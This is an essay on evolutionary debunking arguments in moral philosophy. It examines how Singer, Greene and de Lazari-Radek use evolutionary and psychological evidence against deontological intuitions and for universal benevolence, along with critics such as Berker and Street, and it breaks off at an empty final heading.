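# Evolutionary Debunking in Defence of Utilitarianism: Singer, Greene and de Lazari-Radek

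## Moral intuitions, evolution and the form of a debunking argument

Utilitarianism is the view that we ought to do what produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Critics have long objected that it sometimes implies that an act is right when almost everyone finds it plainly wrong. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer, the American psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek reply that evolution explains many of these reactions, which therefore deserve little trust. They add that the impartial concern at the centre of utilitarianism is not open to the same doubt. The main texts are Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) and de Lazari-Radek and Singer's *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), which they revised for a 2014 book, *The Point of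 View of the Universe*.

A moral intuition is a moral judgement that seems true to someone who has not inferred it from other judgements. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that only consequences ultimately matter. Hedonistic utilitarians take well-being to be pleasure and the absence of pain. Consequentialism's main rival is deontology, the view that duties or rights require or forbid some acts even when doing otherwise would have better consequences. Typical duties include telling the truth and keeping promises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*, the Victorian moralists who defended such duties regarded them as "unconditionally prescribed".

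### The sheriff and the test of intuition

H. J. McCloskey gave one of the best-known versions of the objection to utilitarianism when lynchings in the American South were still possible. A white mob is about to lynch six innocent people in revenge for a rape, and the sheriff can prevent this by framing one innocent man. If one death replaces six and nothing else important changes, a utilitarian seems bound to approve. A utilitarian can point to side effects, such as the loss of trust in the law if the truth comes out. But the critic can stipulate that it never will, and most people still think that the sheriff must not frame the man.

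Singer lays out the reasoning behind such examples. If a moral theory implies that an act is right in a certain case, and we know that the act would be wrong there, then the theory is false. The argument is valid, and its success depends on whether we do know that the act would be wrong. Singer grants that the argument works as long as nobody challenges that judgement. He points out that it does nothing to establish the judgement, or to show what a better theory would look like.

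John Rawls turned this way of arguing into a method. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he proposed that we test moral principles by seeking a "reflective equilibrium", adjusting principles and considered judgements until they fit. Considered judgements are those people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain from the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, which allows only minor changes to our initial judgements, from a wide one, in which we also weigh rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from psychology or biology. Rawls favoured the wide version.

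Singer rejects the comparison with science that lies behind the method. A physicist has to account for observations of a world "out there", and may not discard one without some idea of what went wrong in the measurement. Moral theory instead addresses the question "What ought we to do?", while why we think as we do may be a question for historians. Singer suggests that many people who have given up Christianity keep intuitions about abortion, suicide and voluntary euthanasia shaped by nearly two thousand years of Christian dominance. A moral theory might contradict all our intuitions and still be the best available.

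That last claim establishes only that a moral theory need not *explain* our intuitions. A defender of Rawls can agree and still hold that intuitions are evidence about what we ought to do. To discredit them as evidence, Singer needs to say something about where they come from, and a defender of wide reflective equilibrium can take that into account too. Singer anticipates this reply. He doesn't object to a reflective equilibrium wide enough to let us discard all our ordinary moral beliefs, but he thinks it would be "close to vacuous", because the data a theory has to match would be so changeable that they would hardly constrain it.

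The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. Folke Tersman argues that the method can absorb Singer's point either by refusing to count distorted judgements as considered judgements or by admitting them and revising them in light of the evolutionary theory. T. M. Scanlon concedes that the charge of emptiness is largely correct, but insists that the method still rules out treating a class of judgements in advance as justified on some other basis. This bears on Singer's view because he wants to give special standing to one principle, which he thinks reason supports directly. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, an article that takes its title from de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, sides with them against reflective equilibrium and holds that rational intuition is what counts. On the sheriff case, though, both camps can accept that a good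 enough explanation of an intuition may strip it of its weight, so much depends on whether there is such an explanation.

### Kin selection and reciprocal altruism

Biologists call a behaviour altruistic when it reduces the expected number of the actor's own offspring and raises that of another organism. The definition makes no mention of motives, and it covers ants as well as people. Such behaviour looks like something natural selection should eliminate. In 1964 William Hamilton showed how it can spread when its beneficiaries are relatives, who are likelier than chance to carry copies of the same gene. Biologists now speak of kin selection. Hamilton's rule states the condition:

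*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the expected number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and *b* is the expected number the recipient gains. The coefficient of relatedness, *r*, is the probability that the two share a gene at a given place in the genome through descent from a common ancestor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives *r* as 1/2 for parent and child and 1/8 for full cousins.

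Suppose that helping someone reduces the helper's expected number of offspring by one. If the recipient is the helper's child, the rule requires that *b*/2 be greater than 1, so the benefit must exceed two. For a first cousin, *b*/8 must be greater than 1, so the benefit must exceed eight. The benefit therefore has to be four times as large for a cousin as for a child before selection favours helping. For a stranger, *r* is close to zero, so hardly any benefit is large enough.

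David Hume described this ordering in the eighteenth century. He wrote that we naturally love our own children most, then nephews, then cousins, and strangers least of all, and that our sense of duty follows the same course. Singer thinks that Hume got the pattern right but could not explain it, and that kin selection explains it.

Hamilton's rule does not require animals to calculate *r*, or even to recognise their relatives. A tendency to help whoever is nearby is enough if relatives live close together, and cuckoos exploit this tendency when they leave their eggs in other birds' nests. A "gene for altruism" only makes helping more probable. Field studies support the theory for several species. Helper birds are much more likely to assist relatives than unrelated breeding pairs, and Japanese macaques tend to defend close kin. But Hamilton's rule concerns offspring, not the belief that parents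 have special duties to their children. To explain that belief, we have to suppose that selection produced parental affection, which then shaped opinions about duty. That is plausible, and it is roughly what Hume thought. It also leaves room for culture, which influences human behaviour far more than that of other animals.

Kin selection cannot explain why unrelated animals help one another. Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that helping can benefit the helper when the recipient is likely to return the favour, and he called this mechanism reciprocal altruism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two animals that help each other gain 11 units of fitness each, and two that refuse gain 5 each. When only one helps, the helper gets nothing and the refuser gets 20. In a single encounter, refusing is better whatever the other animal does. Repeated encounters can change this if one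 animal helps at first and then copies whatever its partner did last time. A partner that always refuses then gains 20 in the first round and 5 in each later round, while a partner that always helps gains 11 every round. The refuser is ahead by 25 to 22 after two rounds, but the helper leads by 33 to 30 after three, and the gap keeps growing. For reciprocal altruism to work, the animals must meet often enough and be able to recognise one another.

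Singer uses grooming to show how morality might grow from this. One monkey picks the parasites off another's back, and later they change places. Suppose I want someone to remove my lice and am willing to return the favour. If I help everyone indiscriminately, I will spend my time grooming others and still have lice. I have to tell those who return favours from those who do not, and in doing so I acquire crude notions of fairness and cheating. I form bonds of friendship and loyalty with those who reciprocate, and come to feel obliged to them. Monkeys tend to attack a partner that fails to return the favour. Creatures with language can call reciprocity "right" and cheating "wrong", and it is a small step from there to thinking that the worst cheats should be expelled or punished. Singer argues that punishment and the idea of desert are therefore the counterpart of reciprocal altruism.

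This is a reconstruction, and Singer rightly claims only that many features of human morality "could have grown" out of such practices. He writes more confidently about animals, citing reciprocal behaviour among wolves, wild dogs, dolphins, monkeys and apes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports relatively few clear cases outside our own species, probably because the conditions for reciprocity are uncommon. Vampire bats are a good candidate, since they share blood more readily with bats that have recently shared with them. Human beings living in small, stable groups would have met the conditions easily, so the thin animal record only slightly weakens the account of human morality, though it does leave the route from grooming to desert a conjecture.

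Neither mechanism gives us reason to expect concern for people in general. Singer says that caring about others merely because they belong to our species brings no evolutionary advantage, and that selection between species is too slow and too rare to create one. He allows that competition between small groups may sometimes have favoured self-sacrifice for the group, especially where a group's culture rewarded it. Biologists still argue about how group selection relates to kin selection. But utilitarianism demands impartiality, and devotion to one's own group is still partiality, which means giving extra weight to oneself, one's family or one's group.

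### From explanation to doubt

This history does not show whether partiality is right or wrong. After *The Origin of Species* appeared, Darwin told a friend about a newspaper squib claiming he had proved that "might is right", which he knew he had not done. The Social Darwinists made the mistake in earnest when they argued that the state should not protect the poor because protection interferes with natural selection. Singer refuses to derive an "ought" from an "is" in this way, and he applies the same principle to existing morality. He argues that evolution explains why people recognise duties to kin but does not justify those duties.

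A debunking argument uses the same history for another purpose. In outline it runs:

1. Process P causes people to hold moral belief B.
2. P does not track moral truth; that is, it does not tend to produce beliefs because they are true.
3. So B is unjustified.

Let B be the belief that I ought to rescue my own child before two strangers, and let P be kin selection. Parents who favoured their own children left more copies of their genes in the next generation, which explains why I hold B. This explanation doesn't require that parents really have such a duty. The argument also needs an assumption that is missing from the outline, that I have no other good grounds for B. Someone who came to believe a theorem because of a dream may later find a proof, and the belief would then be justified.

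The conclusion is that B lacks justification, though B may still be true. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, explains this with a distinction from epistemology. A rebutting defeater gives us reason to think a belief is false. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the grounds for the belief, as when we learn that somebody has doctored the evidence for a hypothesis. The hypothesis may still be correct, but we can no longer rely on that evidence. The three steps above provide an undercutting defeater for B.

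Singer does not apply his account of desert to McCloskey's sheriff, but it is easy to do so. If our ancestors evolved to direct their anger at cheats, we will find it outrageous to punish a man who has cheated nobody, whether or not doing so is always wrong. If the debunking argument succeeds, that outrage no longer counts as evidence against utilitarianism. It would not follow that the sheriff ought to frame the man. That would require a positive argument for utilitarianism, which Singer accepts the science cannot provide. The debunking argument avoids the Social Darwinists' mistake because its conclusion is about what we are entitled to believe, and it rests on a principle about evidence rather than a premise that evolved responses are good or bad.

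Both premises are open to dispute. An evolutionary explanation cites ultimate causes, which lie in the history of the species, and Mogensen stresses that these do not compete with proximate causes, which operate within a single life. A belief can have an evolutionary past and also rest on a person's present reasoning. Premise 1 therefore needs evidence that the evolved disposition produces the belief, which is why Singer and Greene turn to experiments on how people judge trolley cases, in which someone must choose between one death and five. Premise 2 depends on what moral truth is. Evolution could easily have led us away from moral truths if they hold independently of our attitudes, as moral realists believe, but such widespread error is harder to imagine if our attitudes help to make moral claims true.

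Global debunking targets all moral beliefs, while selective debunking targets only some. Mogensen places Richard Joyce among the global debunkers. Sharon Street draws a conclusion almost as broad, but only on the assumption that moral realism is true. Singer, Greene and de Lazari-Radek are selective debunkers, so they have more to show. If the fact that natural selection rewards reproduction and not true moral belief were enough to establish premise 2, the argument would undermine every moral belief we owe to selection, including any that utilitarians rely on. A selective debunker therefore has to find a belief with a different source. Singer's candidate is the judgement that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, which he thinks does not come from our evolutionary past and may be a "rational intuition". He admits that separating such judgements from the evolved ones is a large and difficult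 task, but sees no other way to avoid moral scepticism.

### Sidgwick and the dualism of practical reason

The idea of a rational intuition comes from the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he looked for moral principles that remain self-evident on careful reflection. He found that "I ought to speak the truth" and "I ought to keep my promises" do not, but that universal benevolence does. One individual's good, he held, matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", and a rational being is bound to aim at good generally. Sidgwick considered this axiom necessary as a rational basis for utilitarianism. But prudence also seemed self-evident to him: I ought not to prefer a smaller good now to a greater good for myself later. He thought this axiom was implicit in rational egoism, the view that each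 person has reason to promote only their own good, and he found egoism no less authoritative than benevolence. The two conflict when, for instance, I can save several strangers only by giving up a long and happy life. Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason and never resolved it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer believe that the evolutionary argument can resolve it in favour of impartiality.

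Sidgwick asked whether a theory of origins might discredit his axioms. He replied that nobody had ever put forward a theory on which the causes of these beliefs "had a tendency to make them false". This standard requires more of the critic than Premise 2, which requires only that the causes have no tendency to make the beliefs true. By the standard of Premise 2, universal benevolence needs a fuller defence than Sidgwick gave it.

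## Singer and Greene's case against intuitions about harm, aid and punishment

The trolley cases on which Singer and Greene rely come from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson.

### The trolley cases and Singer's argument

In the switch case, a trolley is about to kill five people. You can throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people say you should. In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very large stranger. You are too light to stop the trolley yourself, but if you pushed him off, his body would stop it, killing him and saving the five. Most people say you should not push him.

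One person dies to save five in both cases, so philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies the different verdicts. One proposal, inspired by Kant, is that we may not use a person merely as a means. On the footbridge, we need the stranger's body to stop the trolley, but diverting the trolley onto the side track would save the five even if nobody were there. Thomson replied with the loop case, in which the side track rejoins the main track before reaching the five, and the trolley will stop only because it hits a large man on the loop. Diverting the trolley uses him as a means, yet most people approve of it.

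Singer thinks that the search for a justifying principle is a mistake. His argument has six steps:

1. For most of our evolutionary history, people could attack one another only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing, strangling or using a stick or stone.
2. We therefore evolved immediate emotional responses to violence of that kind.
3. The thought of pushing the stranger triggers such a response. The thought of throwing a switch does not, because nobody could kill in that way until the past century or two.
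4. This explains why we judge the two cases differently.
5. It makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.
6. So we have no reason to think that anything justifies our different judgements.

Step 5 is a moral judgement, and Singer accepts that Greene's data cannot establish it. The conclusion also doesn't settle which of the two judgements should change, so we could accept pushing the stranger or reject pulling the switch. The philosopher Selim Berker (2009) notes in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that Thomson herself came to think a bystander must not divert the trolley.

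Singer decides whether we should push by relying on his rational intuition that one death is a lesser tragedy than five. He doubts that this intuition evolved, because natural selection gave us no general concern for strangers. That inference is hasty, since selection might have shaped the judgement indirectly. But even if Singer is right about its origin, deontologists can agree that five deaths are worse than one and still deny that we may always kill one person to prevent five deaths. Singer's intuition is only about which outcome is worse, so he needs a further premise to conclude that we should push. He softens that conclusion with a distinction borrowed from Sidgwick. Pushing may be right even though it is unwise to praise the person who does it, since people capable of pushing might do it again when it saves nobody.

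### Greene on alarms and rationalisation

Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, builds a general theory on the same contrast. He calls a judgement "characteristically deontological" if it supports the kind of conclusion deontologists typically defend, whatever the person's reasons for making it. Refusing to push the stranger is an example. A "characteristically consequentialist" judgement, such as approving of throwing the switch, is easy to justify by the consequences of the act. Greene hypothesises that quick, automatic emotions usually drive deontological judgements, while consequentialist ones depend on slower processes used for planning and self-control. Psychologists call this a dual-process theory. Greene suspects that emotion plays a part in consequentialist judgement too, but as a kind of currency, giving each consideration a weight that we can set against others, whereas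 the emotions behind deontological judgements work like an alarm that simply commands or forbids.

Deontologists offer reasons for their judgements. Greene replies that people readily invent reasons when they do not know why they have done something. In one experiment, people choosing between identical pairs of tights tended to prefer those on the right, then explained their choice by praising the knit or the elasticity. He thinks theories of rights often arise in the same way. We feel that pushing the stranger is out of the question, and we express this feeling as the idea of a right that no benefit can outweigh.

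Greene illustrates the charge of rationalisation with Alice, who goes on many dates and explains her verdicts on the men by citing their wit, kindness or self-absorption. After scores of dates, you notice that she has liked every man over six foot four and nobody shorter. Without examining any of her reasons, you can conclude that she is rationalising, because height predicts her verdicts and has no plausible connection with the qualities she mentions.

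Greene thinks that rationalist deontologists, who hold that reason discovers our duties independently of our feelings, are in Alice's position. Thomson and Frances Kamm defend intricate theories of rights that permit diverting the trolley and forbid pushing the stranger. These verdicts match our emotional responses, since only pushing sets off an emotional alarm. Kant could have explained the match by supposing that God gave us emotions suited to the moral law. A modern rationalist needs another explanation, and Greene thinks it more likely that rationalists are rationalising their emotional responses.

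Greene's comparison is persuasive only if the emotion is as unrelated to wrongness as height is to wit. A rationalist might say that pushing people to their deaths alarms us because it is a grave wrong. Greene answers that the alarm is a response to how "up close and personal" the harm is, which he considers morally irrelevant. His argument therefore needs the same moral premise as Singer's.

### Distant aid and retribution

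Greene applies the theory to a problem that Singer raised in 1972. Nearly everyone thinks we must save a child drowning in a shallow pond, even if it means muddying our clothes. Few think we have a comparable duty to give up luxuries and save distant children through a charity such as Oxfam. Greene argues that we feel compelled to help only in the first case because our ancestors encountered people drowning in front of them but never had the chance to save anonymous strangers far away through a modest sacrifice.

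The evolutionary explanation is better used against intuitions about distant aid than against those about the footbridge case. An emotional response that evolved for nearby emergencies would not be triggered by distant ones even if we had a duty to help, so its absence is poor evidence that we have no such duty. Singer still has to show that the duty exists, and he argues for it from the principle that we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.

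Deborah Small and George Loewenstein tested a related bias. In their first experiment, as Greene describes it, ten people each received $10, and some of them then lost it by drawing a card marked "LOSE". Each of the others could give part of their money to one of the losers, whose number they drew at random. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and some drew it afterwards. Nobody learned who the recipient was, so "person number 4" was as anonymous as "the person whose number I will draw". The mean gift was 60% higher when people drew the number first, and the median more than doubled. In a later study, people gave to the charity Habitat for Humanity to house a needy family. The mean donation was 25% higher when the charity had already chosen the family.

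It is hard to think of any reason for this pattern, and in a follow-up, people who gave more also reported more sympathy. But Small and Loewenstein measured generosity, not beliefs about duty, and a deontologist need not defend the preference for number 4. The result makes it more credible that our sense of obligation responds to trivial features of a case, but it doesn't show that only such features distinguish saving the child in the pond from giving to Oxfam.

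The last application is to retribution, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not any good comes of it. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people about fining a company whose vaccine had killed a child. In one version, the fine would lead the company to make a safer vaccine. In another, it would make the company abandon a vaccine that did more good than harm and that no other firm could produce. Most said the fine should be the same in both cases. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, the average outrage a case provoked correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with the average punishment people wanted.

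According to Greene, anger at cheats helped to stabilise cooperation. Natural selection could have given us a desire for future cooperation and left us to work out when punishment would serve it. A direct taste for punishing was simpler, just as hunger is simpler than a theory of nutrition, and so we want to punish even when it does no good. Greene argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if a taste that spread for this reason matched an independent truth about desert. He does not infer that every by-product of evolution is mistaken, and he has no objection to loving an adopted child, which is also a by-product.

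Greene also asks where such debunking should stop, and whether he should feel uneasy about loving his children more than other children if he does so only because they share his genes. He leaves the question open in the chapter. He says that consequentialist principles, "while not true", are the best available standard for public decisions. Singer differs from him on this point. When Greene objects that deontological intuitions fail to track the moral truth, he is judging rationalists by their own standard, which he does not claim consequentialism meets.

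### The experimental evidence

In their first brain-imaging study, published in 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned nine people in one experiment and nine others in a second while each person judged more than fifty short dilemmas. They classed a dilemma as "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and did more than deflect an existing threat. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, while impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with reasoning. People who approved of a personal harm took 6.8 seconds on average, compared with 5.0 for those who rejected it, as if they first had to overcome a feeling.

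In 2004 the team tested 32 more people and analysed their results together with those of nine people from the earlier study. In one of the especially hard dilemmas, soldiers will find and kill a group of hidden villagers unless a parent smothers a crying baby, who will die in either case. When people approved of such acts, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with reasoning and self-control, was more active than when they rejected them. So was the posterior cingulate, which researchers associate with emotion. Berker points out that the second result counts against the simplest version of the theory, and that little except introspection supports Greene's distinction between alarms and currencies.

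Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the 2001 data in 2009 and found that the reaction times went against the prediction. The personal dilemmas included cases, such as pushing a hateful boss off a building, that almost everyone rejected at once, and these lowered the average time for refusals. In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), Greene concedes that the 2001 times do not support his theory. He relies instead on a 2008 experiment in which a distracting task slowed consequentialist judgements but not deontological ones. The distraction did not make consequentialist judgements less common. Berker counts this against the theory, but Greene does not.

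The experimental materials are also a problem. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the 2001 dilemmas. A majority found a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only five of the 19 personal dilemmas used in both experiments. Much of the early data therefore has little to do with the dispute between deontology and consequentialism.

Studies of patients with brain damage provide better evidence. Laboratories in Los Angeles, Iowa and Bologna found that people with damage to brain areas involved in emotion approve of harmful sacrifices more often than others do. This suggests that emotion is part of why people usually reject such sacrifices. These findings don't show that the patients judge better, and Berker observes that many people with such damage make disastrous decisions in their own lives. In *Deontology Defended*, Heinzelmann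 (2018) argues that Greene's evidence fits at least as well with the rival view that emotions determine all moral judgements, including utilitarian ones.

Two later studies cast further doubt on the link between utilitarianism and reasoning. In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for a first answer under time pressure and mental load, then let them think again. Most of those who ended with the utilitarian answer had given it at first. Kahane and colleagues (2015) found that people who approved of sacrificing one person to save several were no more inclined than others to accept demanding duties to distant strangers. In one of their studies, such people gave less to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. The experiments on sacrifice therefore reveal little about the impartial concern that Singer wants to defend. These findings don't show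 that the utilitarian verdict on the footbridge is wrong, since people can reach a correct verdict out of callousness.

### Berker's objection

Berker's main objection would stand even if every experiment had succeeded. He rejects the crude argument that emotions are unreliable and reasoning is not, because many philosophers regard emotions as a way of recognising what matters. He also rejects the argument that moral emotions are mere rules of thumb. We can tell that a shortcut in probability is prone to error because we already know the right answers, but in ethics the right answers are in dispute.

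The remaining argument, which Berker considers Greene and Singer's best, is that deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is personal, that this factor is morally irrelevant, and that those intuitions therefore carry no weight. Berker doubts the first premise because of a case of Kamm's. Five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley, and you can save them by pushing the turntable round, but it will crush a bystander. This harm is personal by Greene's 2001 criteria, yet Kamm judges that you may push. The conclusion also does not follow, because deontologists can similarly object that consequentialist intuitions ignore something relevant, such as the separateness of persons.

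Berker's deepest worry concerns the second premise. We judge by reflection that the personal character of a harm is irrelevant, and no brain scan could show it. Once we have made that judgement, Berker argues, it no longer matters which part of the brain produced the intuition or whether emotion was involved, so the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument.

### Greene's replies and what survives

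Greene agrees that his argument needs a moral premise, but denies that this makes the science irrelevant. Suppose research shows that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. To conclude that some of these decisions are unfair, we must also assume that race should not matter. No experiment supports that assumption, but without the research we would not know that race was affecting the decisions.

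He then offers evidence from a 2009 study of four versions of the footbridge case, put to separate groups:

| How the agent makes the stranger fall | Share who approve |
|---|---|
| Pushing him by hand | 31% |
| Pushing him with a pole | 33% |
| Opening a trapdoor with a switch on the bridge | 59% |
| Opening a trapdoor with a switch elsewhere | 63% |

People's judgments depend on whether the agent's own muscles drive the stranger off the bridge, which Greene calls personal force. Touch and distance don't make much difference. The effect of personal force remained when Greene and his colleagues allowed for people's doubts about whether the plan would work. Hardly anyone will defend personal force as morally important, and Cushman and Greene (2011) report that people often disown its influence when they notice it. One participant wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling", meaning that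 the indirect method had made the act seem more passive.

This answers the claim that the science adds nothing to the argument, though what it adds comes from psychology. Greene says that brain scans are not essential to the argument, so Berker is right about neuroscience in the narrow sense. Greene also concludes only that our trolley judgements are "at least somewhat unreliable". About four people in ten still object when a switch drops the stranger through a trapdoor, and personal force cannot explain their objection. They may be objecting to using him as a means, which the same study found also affects people's judgements. Greene expects this factor to be a by-product of how the brain represents actions, but the 2009 results do not show that.

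Greene argues that unreliable intuitions are a problem for deontology in particular. He says that consequentialists consciously count lives, so personal force cannot be what moves them, while deontologists build theories to fit their intuitions, so their theories lose more support when those intuitions prove unreliable. This is a fair objection to someone who treats every trolley intuition as evidence. It is weaker against a deontologist who sets aside the effect of personal force and keeps the rule against using people.

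In a more ambitious reply, Greene compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are efficient, but they depend on trial and error, whether our own, our culture's or our ancestors', so it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they handled fundamentally new problems well. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) argues that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, restates Greene's reason as the claim that we should trust conscious reasoning over automatic emotion when a problem is unfamiliar, and criticises this notion of unfamiliarity.

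The idea that automatic settings deserve trust where our ancestors had experience causes trouble in the footbridge case. According to Singer, pushing someone to their death is a familiar kind of violence, while throwing a switch is new. Our reaction against pushing should then be more trustworthy than our reaction to the switch. Greene could reply that killing one person to save five was never a familiar problem, but then the age of the method does little to discredit the reaction. The idea is more useful for global poverty, where both the need and the means of meeting it are new. Even there, it supports reasoning without settling which moral theory to reason with. Greene allows that someone could consciously apply Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle.

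Some deontologists can accept nearly all of the psychology. In a comment published alongside Greene's 2008 chapter, Mark Timmons pointed out that deontology does not have to be rationalist. If moral judgements in general rest on emotion, finding emotion behind judgements about rights and duties does not discredit them, and there is no coincidence between feeling and independent truth to explain. Greene replies, in a passage Berker quotes, that the patterns in these emotions still "reflect the influence of morally irrelevant factors". That is a good reason to correct for personal force, and perhaps for distance, but it gives a non-rationalist deontologist no reason to give up the feelings that remain. Greene cannot object that those feelings fail to match a moral truth, since he says the same of consequentialism.

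## De Lazari-Radek and Singer's case for universal benevolence and against egoism

In 2005 Singer relied on a rational intuition that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, but he did not explain in any detail how evolved creatures could come to have such an intuition. He and de Lazari-Radek offer an explanation in their 2012 article and revise it in chapter 7 of *The Point of View of the Universe*. For most of his career Singer had followed R. M. Hare, who understood moral judgements as prescriptions that we must be willing to apply to everyone, and he had derived preference utilitarianism from this view. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) recalls that he came to accept hedonistic utilitarianism and the objectivity of ethics while working on the book with de Lazari-Radek.

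When Singer became a moral realist, he had to explain how we detect independent moral truths, a problem that doesn't arise for someone who thinks moral judgements are prescriptions. Sharon Street had argued in 2006 that evolution leaves realists without a good explanation.

### Street's dilemma and Darwin's bees

Street starts from the premise that natural selection has deeply influenced what we value, and asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truth. If they say there is no relation, then selection shaped our judgements without regard to their truth, and only luck could have made many of them true. If they say there is a relation, they have to explain how selection led our ancestors towards moral truths. Street thinks this explanation is poor science, because a simpler explanation of the same attitudes is that they helped people leave descendants.

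Darwin suggested that if we had evolved to live like hive bees, mothers would think they ought to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick replied that this might cast doubt on the particular duties of common-sense morality, but not on the abstract principle of utilitarianism. Unlike the bees' duty to kill, universal benevolence does not depend on how a species reproduces, so a reasoning bee could accept it and ask whether the killing does any good.

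Sidgwick's answer works well for common-sense duties, but it gives no grounds for choosing between his two remaining principles. The egoist principle, "Always do what is best for yourself", is as abstract as the principle of benevolence, and the bee could accept it too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore need an argument that distinguishes benevolence from egoism.

### Reason as a package

They grant Street that evolution shaped much of our moral thinking, and that perceiving moral truths would have brought our ancestors no reproductive advantage. They then argue as follows:

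1. Selection can explain concern for relatives, for partners in cooperation and perhaps for one's own group. It cannot explain equal concern for all strangers, which tends to reduce reproductive success.
2. Selection can explain our capacity to reason, which solved problems that threatened our ancestors' survival.
3. Reason "comes as a package". Selection could not keep the useful parts and discard the rest.
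4. Creatures that can reason may therefore discover truths that do nothing for their survival, as we have in advanced mathematics and physics.
5. Universal benevolence is such a truth.

The third step explains how a belief could persist even though it reduces reproductive success. Someone convinced that strangers matter equally may give away resources that would have helped their own children. But if selection could remove that conviction only by removing the ability to plan and draw conclusions, losing that ability would reduce reproductive success more than the conviction does.

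Schultz's review of the book, also titled *The Point of View of the Universe*, quotes its definition of reason, which includes not only valid inference but also the ability to reject arbitrary distinctions and to understand self-evident moral truths. A sceptic can agree that the abilities to plan and to do mathematics come as a package and still doubt that the package includes a grasp of moral truth. Hauskeller argues in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015) that the unity of reason would explain how we could have acquired the ability to grasp moral truths, but does not show that we did.

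The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) themselves observe, in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, that a mathematical capacity that did not track the truth would not have helped our ancestors to survive. Selection therefore favoured counting correctly, and higher mathematics extends that skill. But by their own account, selection never favoured moral judgements for being true.

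This is also why people disagree about which horn of Street's dilemma de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept. They write that they "have taken the second horn", meaning that there is some relation between the evolved capacity to reason and the capacity to grasp moral truths. Aubé Beaudoin (2015), in *La réponse naturelle*, replies that they have really taken the first. Street asks whether selection pushed our evaluative attitudes towards the truth, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer's explanation of reason involves no such push. Aubé Beaudoin is right on Street's formulation, so they still have to explain why a faculty that evolved for other purposes should arrive at moral truths. According to Crisp, they answer that if the utilitarian principle is true a priori, meaning that we can know it without evidence from experience, we should expect rational beings to converge on it. That would make our success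 more than luck, but only if the principle is a truth of this kind.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer rest universal benevolence on self-evidence and do not derive it from kin altruism. A more modest argument would start from our concern for our own children and extend it to everyone, because the line between our children and other people's is arbitrary. Guy Kahane objects that extending an unjustified practice does not justify it. If we tell a madman who counts the blades of grass in his garden that the garden's boundary is arbitrary, he may conclude that he should count blades of grass everywhere. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this objection.

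### Three conditions for trusting an intuition

People have found all sorts of things self-evident, so the authors propose three conditions. An intuition has "the highest possible degree of reliability" if:

1. careful reflection leads to the conviction that it is self-evident;
2. other careful thinkers have reached it independently;
3. there is no plausible explanation of it as the outcome of a psychological process that does not track the truth.

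An intuition that fails the third condition may still be true, but we have less reason to rely on it. Sidgwick had required clear and precise terms, self-evidence on careful reflection, consistency with other self-evident propositions, and agreement among experts. The consistency requirement caused him trouble because egoism and universal benevolence conflict. They cannot both be as certain as they seem, and his requirements gave him no way to decide which to doubt. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's third condition is meant to settle this. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, puts the proposal comparatively: when two widely shared intuitions conflict and we can explain only one of them by a process that does not track the truth, we have good reason to prefer the other.

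De Lazari-Radek and Singer think universal benevolence meets all three conditions. Sidgwick found it self-evident after long reflection. They say leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism have arrived at something like it. Evolution does not directly explain it, "nor is there any other obvious non-truth-tracking explanation". Rational egoism also struck Sidgwick as self-evident, but it fails the third condition, because creatures that look after themselves tend to live longer and leave more offspring.

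Most people feel sure that they owe more to their own children than to other people's. Sidgwick thought this "certainly not" self-evident when the other children's happiness depends on us just as much, and kin selection explains why we feel it so strongly. De Lazari-Radek and Singer leave open whether parents have special duties, but hold that anyone who believes in such duties must justify them by something other than the strength of the feeling. A utilitarian could say, for instance, that children usually do best when their own parents look after them.

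If this is right, we no longer have grounds to think egoism is as rational as benevolence. Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason then disappears, and we always have most reason to do what is impartially best. In their 2016 reply, de Lazari-Radek and Singer call the argument "persuasive but not decisive".

### Whether egoism is an evolved belief

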